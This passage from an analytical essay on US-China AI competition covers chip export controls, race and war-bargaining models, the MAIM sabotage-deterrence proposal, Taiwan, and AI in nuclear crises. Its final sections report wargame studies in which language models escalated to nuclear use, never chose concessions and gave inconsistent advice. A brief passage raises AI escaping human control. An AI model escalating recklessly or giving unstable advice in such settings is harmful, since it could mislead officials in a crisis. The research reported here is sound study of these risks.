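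Rendall and his co-authors also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, who goes further. He argues that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence in order to dominate the world is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these people probably believe the story, but others may be exaggerating, and much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that stand to gain from lighter regulation. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, for example, has stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and his co-authors compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a narrow interest in confrontation overstated a foreign threat.

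Who says there is a race, and why, doesn't settle whether there is one. The events of September 2026 also complicate this account, because the heads of two leading American labs were asking to slow down and politicians answered that China would catch up. The claim that there is a race no longer seems to depend on the companies that did so much to spread it.

The claim that the two countries are in a race could also become true. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if it comes to believe that the United States is racing for dominance. Mutual suspicion is already well established. Shortly before the summit, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each country sees the other as the problem.

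### Chips and the size of the American lead

The United States is ahead, and its lead is larger in chips than in models. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best that American companies have released. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending American policy at the time, so his estimate deserves some caution.

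Developers train their largest AI models on tens of thousands of specialised chips working together, and the best of these chips are American designs, mostly Nvidia's. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that handles export controls, has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Exporters need a licence, which BIS can refuse. The controls also cover many chips that other countries make with American technology. The aim is to deny Chinese companies the computing power to build and run the most advanced AI, for military or civilian purposes.

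The US has changed which AI chips China can buy several times. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's best chips, but it remains the most advanced chip China can buy under licence. Nvidia had long argued that a ban would give the Chinese market to Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, and that America is better off if Chinese developers depend on American chips.

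So far, there have been too few sales to test this argument much. The licensed chips were still not selling in mid-September 2026 (Stan 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In November, Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" from China, which he attributed to China's efforts to develop its own chips.

The controls had a gap, because a Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could still rent time on one in another country. BIS set out to close it with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. BIS (2026) describes the purpose as stopping companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains how the rule works:

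- An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of them.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 rates about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder for an operator to stay under the limit by splitting up the work.
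- Data centres that already provide this much must get a licence within 90 days or risk losing access to future exports.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, unless the buyer is American, because BIS thinks that chips sold there may end up in China.

A Chinese company can still rent enough chips abroad for ordinary business, but it would need far more than the limit to train a model that competes with the best, since leading developers were already building clusters of 100,000 chips in 2024. The word "knows" weakens the rule, because customers may hide who owns them.

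The controls can both lengthen the American lead and push China to build its own chip supply, though at different times. China has to make do with fewer and worse chips now, while its chip makers gain customers and experience that could end the shortage later. The H200 episode suggests that selling to China again may not reverse the push for self-sufficiency. If Chinese companies are holding back from buying H200s despite being short of computing power, either to support Chinese chip makers or because Beijing wants them to, that push will continue whatever Washington licenses.

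Chips are also where the two countries come closest to racing in the strict sense, in which each acts because of what the other does. But export controls, unlike racing, extend a lead by slowing the rival rather than speeding up the leader. In Armstrong's model, holding a rival back makes the leader safer only if enmity grows by a smaller proportion than the lead. If the controls lengthened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety would stay at 0.4.

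### Three dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues think a race would be a mistake even from a purely American point of view, for three reasons. The simplest is that at most one country can win, and it might not be the United States.

They also think a race would make war more likely. It would encourage states to automate military decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones, and it would leave each side unsure how strong the other was. Unlike missiles or aircraft, AI is hard to count, so two governments could enter a crisis, each believing it would win.

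Their third danger, which has no precedent in earlier arms races, is that AI itself could escape human control. A race leaves less time to work out how to make advanced AI reliably do what people want, and it draws money and researchers away from the problem. Secrecy makes public debate harder, and rivals become less willing to do safety research together. Officials may come to consider losing to the rival worse than a serious risk of losing control of AI, much as people who said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War considered defeat worse than the risk of nuclear war.

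Rendall and his co-authors want the United States and China to research AI safety together, and want the United States to share its safety findings even if China offers nothing in return. Neither country gains if the other loses control of its AI. They prefer this more modest approach to a global ban, which they think would be hard to verify and might not last, because better algorithms could eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. Their approach depends largely on whether researchers can share what makes a system safer without revealing how to make it more powerful, which is not always easy.

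### The case for an American lead

The case for staying ahead holds even if China isn't racing now, as long as it would catch up if the United States stopped. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in an influential essay in June 2024. He expected AI to speed up its own development so much that a short lead could turn into overwhelming power. A dictatorship that built superintelligence first might use it to make its rule permanent. In his view, a democracy with a comfortable lead, unlike a country in a close race, could stop near the end and "cash in" part of its lead by spending the time on safety. It could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

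The race models give this some support, since in them a longer lead can make the leader safer and one lab's restraint achieves little on its own. A country that stopped alone might leave the most dangerous stage to someone less careful. It also matters where the leading companies are, because Amodei could publicly warn against his own industry and contradict his president, while the head of a Chinese company would run a much greater risk by doing the same under Xi. Bessent adds a more immediate reason, that American labs need their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using.

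Rendall and colleagues object that a monopoly on superintelligence could create a dictator in America just as it could in China. They add that the plan assumes China wouldn't attack before the United States succeeded, and that the United States could then frighten China into accepting its rules or else disarm it with bearable losses. Others they cite doubt that a lead would last, since spies could steal whatever produced it.

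The most serious objection seems to be that the leading country may not use its lead to pause. A country eight months ahead can pause for at most eight months before its rival catches up, and the lead makes it no safer unless it does pause. In September, Trump treated the lead as something to preserve, and therefore as a reason not to add guardrails. A government that reasons this way will never decide that its lead is long enough to allow a pause. Rendall and his co-authors say that the administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be under control. That is somewhat harsh after the June order, which in effect offered to use up to 30 days of the lead to check each new model, although 30 days is not much time.

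Aschenbrenner's supporters can reply that a country can't use a lead to make AI safer unless it has one, and that a government may become more cautious once the danger is obvious. This is a fair point, but it supports some policies much better than others. Chip controls and better protection against theft extend the lead without making American AI any more dangerous. Refusing to regulate may also extend it, but only by giving up some of the safety that the lead was meant to provide.

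### Whether the rivalry has cost any safeguards

American politicians have used China as a reason not to adopt new safeguards, as Trump and Johnson did in September 2026. It is harder to show that rivalry with China, rather than competition between companies, led anyone to drop an existing safeguard.

One possible case is President Biden's 2023 order, which required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, and three days later he made "global AI dominance" the aim of American policy. But the Republican Party had promised during the election campaign to repeal the order, complaining that it held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, so Trump would quite possibly have revoked it even if China had no AI industry.

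In February 2025 Google removed from its published principles a promise not to develop AI for weapons. Two senior executives explained the new principles by pointing to global competition for leadership in AI, and said that democracies should lead. They didn't name China but probably meant it. Google also had a commercial reason to drop the promise, which shut it out of military contracts that its American competitors could bid for. The promise limited what Google's AI could be used for, so dropping it doesn't show that Google became less careful about keeping AI under control.

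The United States dropped a third safeguard mainly for other reasons. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system and are needed to copy it. According to Morrison Foerster, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and American allies. BIS formally withdrew the control on weights in November 2026, in the same document that tightened the limits on chips.

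Public explanations don't reliably show how much competition with China affects decisions about AI safeguards. Competition is a more respectable reason for dropping a safeguard than profit, so companies and officials will tend to mention it even when it wasn't the deciding reason. But its effect can also be underestimated, because a company that never proposes a safeguard for fear of falling behind China leaves no record of that choice. Congress has done little to regulate AI, and *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes division there as well as fear of losing to China. A divided Congress might have done just as little without the rivalry.

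## Fear of falling behind: sabotage, preventive attack and brinkmanship

A government that fears losing an AI race can cut safeguards to go faster, or attack the country in the lead while there is still time. It need not be reckless or mistaken to consider an attack. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why.

War is destructive, so two states should both do better by dividing what they dispute roughly as a war would divide it. Fearon found two obstacles that can keep even rational leaders from such a deal. States hide how strong and determined they are, and they can't always be sure that a rival will keep a bargain. Political scientists call the second obstacle the *commitment problem*, and it is most dangerous when power is shifting. A rising state can offer generous terms today, but it will be able to demand better ones when it is stronger, and no court can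 hold it to its earlier promise.

Suppose two equally strong states divide a prize worth 1 in each of ten periods. If one of them goes to war at the start, it has a 50% chance of taking the whole prize for all ten periods, which is worth 5 on average. It also loses *C* in the fighting, so war is worth 5 − *C*. If it stays at peace, its rival will grow stronger, and its own share will fall to 30% from the second period. The rival can give up the entire prize in the first period, but can't credibly promise more than 30% after that. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so war is better for it than peace if *C* is below 1.3.

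| Share after the first period | Most that peace can be worth | War pays if *C* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 5.05 | never |
| 30% | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 0% | 1 | 4 |

Equal shares throughout would give each state 5, which both would prefer to any war that caused them losses. They can't have this because the rising state would stop sharing equally once it was strong enough.

The table also shows why a sudden shift is worse than a small one. A rival can make up for a fall to 45% with a generous offer in the first period, but no first-period offer can make up for a fall to 10%. If Aschenbrenner is right that a short lead in AI could become overwhelming, this is one reason to worry more about AI than about ordinary economic growth. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, treats the commitment problem as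 a bigger danger than hidden information.

The declining state in Fearon's model fears the peace it will have to accept later, not an attack by its rival. The two states understand each other's motives perfectly, so clearer communication wouldn't help, but the rising state could help by limiting or sharing its new strength. Fearon sees an example in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too.

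*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes something similar for AI. An AI model costs almost nothing to copy, so the leading country could erase the other's disadvantage by sharing its best model. Since neither government would trust the other to do this, the two would jointly fund the world's leading lab and split the computing power for running its models about equally. In the example, this would keep the shares near 50% and remove the motive for war. But the plan would work only if neither government could secretly build a better model elsewhere, and American chip controls are meant to prevent an equal split of computing power.

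### What nuclear weapons leave possible

In this example, a war is never worth fighting if its losses exceed 4, even for a state that expects to get nothing afterwards. A country that lost its major cities would lose far more than that in almost any dispute, so a deliberate all-out war between nuclear powers makes no sense on these numbers. It could make sense only to leaders who think they could destroy the rival's nuclear weapons first, or who consider defeat in AI as bad as nuclear war.

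Sabotage involves much smaller losses. Suppose a state loses 0.3 by running a covert operation that has a one-in-four chance of keeping the shares at 50% for the remaining nine periods. If the state otherwise expects a 30% share, the operation's expected benefit is 0.25 × 9 × 0.2 = 0.45, which leaves a net gain of 0.15. If the operation could also set off a nuclear war, which the state values at −100, the state would go ahead only if it put the chance of that below 0.15%. A state that expects its share to fall to 10% would accept a chance of up to 0.6%. The numbers are invented, but they show how fear of falling further behind can make a government accept several times the risk of disaster without valuing peace any less.

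History gives some reason to take the risk of preventive attack seriously. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But those wars came before nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would start a war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

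China may not want to attack even if it is behind. Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation suggests in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that Beijing might let the Americans build AGI first, steal what it could and try to use the technology better. It might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company. As a counterexample, Mueller cites Japan, which started a disastrous war in 1941 because its leaders thought the alternative was worse.

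### Threats that leave something to chance

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote about nuclear strategy in the 1960s, explained how a state can put pressure on a rival when war would ruin both. A threat to start a nuclear war on purpose is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A state can make a more believable threat by doing something that might lead to war without anyone deciding on it, such as sending warships to stop another country's ships. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". The other side must then back down or keep sharing the risk.

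Fearon compares conflicts between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares nuclear crises to auctions in which states bid by accepting a risk of catastrophe, so a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. In the sabotage example, the state that expects 10% can outbid the one that expects 30%, because it will accept a 0.6% risk of nuclear war and the other will accept at most 0.15%.

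Neither side knows the other's limit, however, and each has a reason to exaggerate its own. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders took little notice, because Russia would have said the same if it were bluffing. Fearon points out that this difficulty pushes states towards actions that are believable because they are dangerous, such as mobilising an army.

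A crisis over AI would be harder to manage than the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962 American aircraft photographed the Soviet missile sites, and American forces could later watch ships carry the missiles away. In an AI crisis, each government might not know whether the other had a decisive system, how soon it would have one, or whether it had stopped work. The country that was behind might take a grave risk to prevent a breakthrough that wasn't coming. If the leader gave in and stopped work, its rival might not believe it, because outsiders couldn't see that the work had stopped.

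To prove that it was far from a breakthrough, the leader would have to reveal its progress. Inspectors would face the same difficulty. Fearon describes a military version of this problem before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904. Russian leaders refused to compromise because they underestimated the Japanese army, but Japan couldn't correct them by explaining how it planned to win, because that would have made victory less likely.

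### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments can use the threat of sabotage to create stability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

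The main trigger is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, distinguishes this from today's research, in which AI assists people. A recursion could make a short lead permanent or end in loss of control, so rivals would have a reason to intervene whether they expected the project to succeed or fail, and promises of peaceful use would not reassure them.

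States would respond first with spying and covert interference, then with open cyberattacks, and with physical attacks on data centres only as a last resort. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)*, which describes a similar arrangement, also includes attacks on the supply of chips. It cites three precedents: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, which did not stop the country from building nuclear weapons.

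MAIM is supposed to be stable because both sides' AI projects are easy to sabotage and both sides know it. Advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of equipment, in data centres that are too large and hot to hide easily underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most labs is lax and that states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A government that expects a rival to wreck its project gains little by rushing to finish it. The threat is that the project will fail, so MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, does not depend on punishing the attacker or even knowing who it was.

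Governments would still have to maintain this balance. Under the proposal, they would discuss which projects they consider intolerable, start with mild sabotage as a warning, and build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals took it as preparation for a bid for dominance. Later they would add inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this would delay the most dangerous projects for some years, until the rivals had a more dependable arrangement.

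### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

Wildeford complains in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an essay with Oscar Delaney, that it is unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. MAIM seems to describe the present poorly. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most leading AI companies were planning a recursion in 2025, so the threat of sabotage was not yet deterring them.

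Critics also doubt that governments could agree on a *red line*, a threshold that would provoke an attack. David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections it would take months or years. They add that a vague red line can still work. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on essential infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be.

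That comparison is weaker than they suggest. Everyone would notice if America's power grid failed, so doubt about the exact threshold makes attackers cautious. A recursion is harder to notice because it takes place inside a company's computers. It may also have no clear beginning, since labs can hand over research to AI one task at a time.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) examines how well rivals can see each other's AI progress. American spies might notice China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. They might also miss a better algorithm that needed few chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers with a model that cost much less to build than its American competitors' models. Better spying would reduce these mistakes,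 but spies who can measure a rival's progress can probably also steal some of its advances.

Uncertainty can also give both sides a reason to attack first, if each thinks the other may attack on suspicion. This would be a *pre-emptive* attack, made to get ahead of an expected attack, rather than a preventive one, made to stop a long-term decline. Powell (2006) showed that the same basic commitment problem underlies both.

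Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make a superintelligence race dangerous even without MAIM. They are right, and their proposals for inspection and regular talks would reduce the danger. But MAIM also encourages governments to prepare sabotage in advance, so a government that misread the evidence would have the means to act on its mistake.

Sabotage is also harder when computing is dispersed. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs working on the most advanced models, many spread over several sites. Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that a saboteur need only disrupt the few largest projects. This is reasonable while training depends on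 very large data centres, but the sabotage would have to come early, because a finished model can be copied and moved.

MAIM's critics and supporters disagree over whether it is good for AI projects to be easy to sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the US AI industry more resilient, so that attacking it is less worthwhile. In the sabotage example, if the chance of success falls from one in four to one in ten, the operation is no longer worthwhile for a state that otherwise expects 30%, because it would give up 0.3 to gain only 0.18. A state that expects 10% would still gain slightly, but the risk of nuclear war it would accept falls from 0.6% to 0.06%.

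Resilience helps less if the attacker can turn to more destructive weapons. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage in other ways, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile attacks alone, which would be dangerously unstable. I still think resilience is the better policy, because it protects against false alarms and thieves as well as deliberate attacks, and it doesn't require trusting the rival's judgement. It should come with enough openness that the rival doesn't mistake it for preparation for a final sprint.

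Mueller and two RAND colleagues also questioned whether MAIM would deter anyone. A state would lose its project whether it stopped voluntarily or a rival sabotaged it, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, because it would force a determined state to spend money on protection and might steer it towards less risky methods. This argument supports delaying a rival more than deterring one. Hendrycks and Khoja also concede that if states are rational and don't cooperate, "escalation is unavoidable". MAIM is therefore most stable when rivals agree on inspections and limits, and the threat of sabotage is at best a way to get them to negotiate.

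### Whether AI could cancel nuclear deterrence

How much a state should fear falling behind depends partly on whether its nuclear weapons would still protect it. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with the only superintelligence might escape nuclear retaliation and could then dominate everyone else. Fearon disagrees in the Perry World House volume. AI would have to enable either a nearly perfect defence or a first strike that completely disarmed the enemy to cancel nuclear deterrence, and he considers both unlikely.

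A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores almost simultaneously. If the target has 200 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is about 13%. At 99.9% for each weapon it is 82%, which still leaves nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one survives for retaliation. The attacker couldn't rehearse the whole operation, so it would have little reason to trust even that estimate. Fearon doesn't expect any AI to overcome this problem, because better reasoning can't supply missing information about a unique and very complicated event.

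The calculation overestimates deterrence if one fault could disable many weapons at once, as a cyberattack on the system that sends launch orders might. Fearon proposes isolating such systems more strictly from outside networks and using strong encryption with printed codes where they must communicate. He adds that the disruption would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

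A perfect missile defence would have to cope with decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably. Even if it did, an enemy could deliver bombs by other means, such as undersea drones. Fearon notes that Russia's work on a nuclear-powered torpedo seems to be partly a response to American missile defence.

Fearon's argument is persuasive about countries with large, well-protected arsenals, but less reassuring if AI advances faster than their governments can build new submarines or replace their communications. He accepts that countermeasures could start dangerous arms races, and that fear of a first strike could make leaders act hastily in a crisis even if the strike would fail. He also sets aside the most extreme possibilities, such as AI that can control people's minds, because no policy could deal with them. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being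 improbable.

If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons limit how much a laggard can lose. North Korea is tiny and poor compared with the United States, but its arsenal makes an invasion extremely unlikely. China or the United States could protect its vital interests in the same way if it lost the AI race. In the earlier example, the loser's share of what it cares most about might fall to 45% rather than 10%, and an attack to prevent the fall would not be worthwhile. If Fearon is wrong, a race is dangerous whoever leads it, because the laggard would have good reason to strike before it lost its deterrent. A commentary from LawAI, a law and AI research institute, makes the same two-sided argument against the belief that the winner will rule the world.

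### Taiwan

Nuclear weapons protect a country's own territory much better than they settle disputes over other places. The most dangerous such dispute between the United States and China is over Taiwan. Beijing claims the self-governing island, while Washington sells it arms and leaves open whether American forces would defend it. Taiwan also makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, including those TSMC makes for Nvidia.

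Taiwan's factories give the United States a stronger reason to defend the island, since its lead in AI depends on them. In Fearon's auction, the United States would bid higher, and China might be less willing to challenge it. But if a crisis began, both sides would be willing to run more risk. If the United States came to rely less on the factories, it would have less reason to defend Taiwan, and Beijing might decide it was better off waiting.

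Taiwan's chip factories give China reasons both for and against moving against the island. Capturing them would be of limited use because they depend on foreign equipment, including machines from the Dutch company ASML, and they might not survive a war. Chinese industry also buys chips from Taiwan and would suffer if production stopped. But American export controls already deny China most of the best chips made there, so a halt in production would hurt American AI more than Chinese AI. A Chinese government that thought it was about to lose the AI race permanently could slow its rival by blockading Taiwan, without attacking American soil.

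This makes Taiwan a serious problem for MAIM. If sabotage can include attacks on the chip supply, China's most obvious target is Taiwan, which the United States might fight to defend. A blockade is also a threat that leaves something to chance, because any encounter between warships could escalate.

AI might also affect the fighting itself. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion of Taiwan. But he expects AI to favour defenders on the whole, because attackers have to expose themselves to take territory, and an army crossing the Taiwan Strait would be very exposed. Mueller points out that in a war over Taiwan, each great power might also attack the other's AI industry, even if AI had not caused the war.

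China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the chip industry, so AI is unlikely to be the main reason for a war there, but it could affect the timing. Chinese leaders have a reason to wait if they expect their own chip makers to catch up, and a reason to act sooner if they expect the United States to gain a permanent advantage. Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI, wins" is therefore risky, because it could encourage them to act sooner.

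In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that Taiwan's disputed status was already raising fears of a conflict between the United States and China, and that an AI race would make a crisis in the strait more likely to end in war. Trump and Xi were still talking in November, but chip controls tightened that month, further reducing China's stake in keeping Taiwan's factories running.

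## AI advice and automation in a military crisis

Suppose an American and a Chinese warship collide during a blockade of Taiwan. Each government has to find out what happened, work out what the other intends, draw up options, prepare targets in case fighting starts, and talk to the other side. AI can help with all of these tasks without controlling any weapons. It mostly makes the work faster, which could give leaders more time to think or push them to act sooner.

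### What the two militaries have adopted

The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a programme to connect sensors and commanders across the armed forces, divides the work into "sense", "make sense" and "act". According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), AI's role is mainly in "make sense", where it sorts and analyses incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. One of the strategy's five priorities is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications into the programme.

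In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US promised to keep a person "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise still allows a lot of AI use in the work that leads up to a decision. Hirsh (2025) reported in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* that Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists knew of no standing Pentagon guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command.

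According to Salem in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*, Admiral Richard Correll, who commands US nuclear forces as head of Strategic Command, said in 2026 that the Pentagon was modernising nuclear command and control while also integrating AI and autonomous systems. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* quotes him as saying that the first country to fully and responsibly harness AI for sensing, analysis, planning and command "will have a profound, possibly existential advantage". He also wanted to preserve human judgement, but a commander who believes that being first brings such an advantage will find it hard to delay adopting AI.

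There is less public evidence about China. Its 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. A chapter on military AI and catastrophic risk by Maas, Matteucci and Cooke cites Chinese commentators who expect AI to improve virtually every part of military operations. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) lists China, the United States and Russia as countries experimenting with AI advice in their command structures to shorten the time between spotting a target and firing at it. These sources don't establish how much Chinese commanders rely on AI, or whether it has any role in China's nuclear forces. China and the United States are among the seven nuclear-armed states that have said people will stay in control of nuclear use.

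### Warning of an attack

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles at the Soviet Union. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real American attack would be far larger and decided not to report the warning as an attack. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* questions whether anyone can know if an AI system would have reached the same conclusion, since Soviet doctrine favoured immediate retaliation.

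A modern warning system might avoid a false alarm that an older one would raise. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that AI can recognise patterns faster than people and analyse data more comprehensively, which could give leaders more time to calm a crisis. But AI could also report an attack that isn't happening, and such mistakes are hard to avoid because real attacks are rare.

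Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that an attack is under way on a tense night. The warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of nights without one. If the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is still only about 9%. A second alarm from a system with the same error rates raises it to about 91%, but only if the two systems err independently. If both use the same AI model, or models trained on similar data, whatever caused a false alarm in one may cause a false alarm in the other, and the chance could stay close to 9%. Developers also have no data from real nuclear missile attacks, so they have to train the systems on simulated ones.

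Hackers could add to the confusion by creating a false alarm or hiding a real attack. AI can help defend warning systems, but Rendall and colleagues point out that it can also help an adversary break into them. Even a hack that only steals information could be dangerous in a crisis, because the victim may not know whether the intruder was spying or preparing to switch the system off.

Better sensors can be dangerous even when they work, because a country that fears losing its hidden missiles may want to use them sooner.

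### Analysis and targeting

AI has already made it much quicker to turn raw information into targets. Kahn et al. report that an American army corps using Maven, a system that helps to find targets in images and other data, needed only 20 people for work that had taken a staff of more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. In a crisis, this speed could let commanders check more evidence before they act. It could also give a president a list of targets before diplomats have established whether the collision was an accident.

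According to Hirsh, experts worry that decisions about nuclear and conventional targets are becoming harder to separate. China has missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, so an American system searching for conventional launchers could put part of China's nuclear force on its target list. Beijing might then see an attack that Washington meant to keep conventional as the start of an attempt to disarm China.

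### Language models as crisis advisers

Staff officers could also ask language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to draft options or predict a rival's response, but early tests were discouraging. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in simulated conflicts. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a US–China wargame that had no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the details of the scenario.

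Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, through 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, each player predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly picked an action from a ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one and notified only the player whose move it had changed.

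At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, and at least one side threatened a nuclear attack on the enemy's homeland in 76%. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the accident rule caused it the other two times, after GPT-5.2 had picked something less extreme. No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

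Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, a model that shows restraint only when there is no deadline would be a poor crisis adviser, because deadlines are common in real crises.

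Payne's rules also rewarded escalation. The player who took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the difference in aggression, and enough territory won the game. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, tried a game without a set goal. Two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute could decide what they wanted and describe their moves freely. They avoided war, even after League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The game turned nuclear only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

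League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they don't know whether the missing goal or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results. If the missing goal explains it, that is only partly reassuring, because "Resolve this on our terms" is the sort of instruction a government might give an adviser.

The largest test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about nuclear escalation. The models had no opponent and no score to win. The test varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. They recommended actual use in less than 2%.

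Part of the gap between that result and Payne's 95% comes from what each study counts. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions across both players, and a game counted if either player used nuclear weapons even once. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games of that length would include at least one use. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rewards for escalation, provocation by an opponent and differences between the models.

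Jensen and his co-authors also found that the models were unreliable. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asks only once has no way of knowing that another attempt might have produced the opposite advice.

Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. Answers recommending nuclear use averaged 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, which may partly reflect the countries' real nuclear policies.

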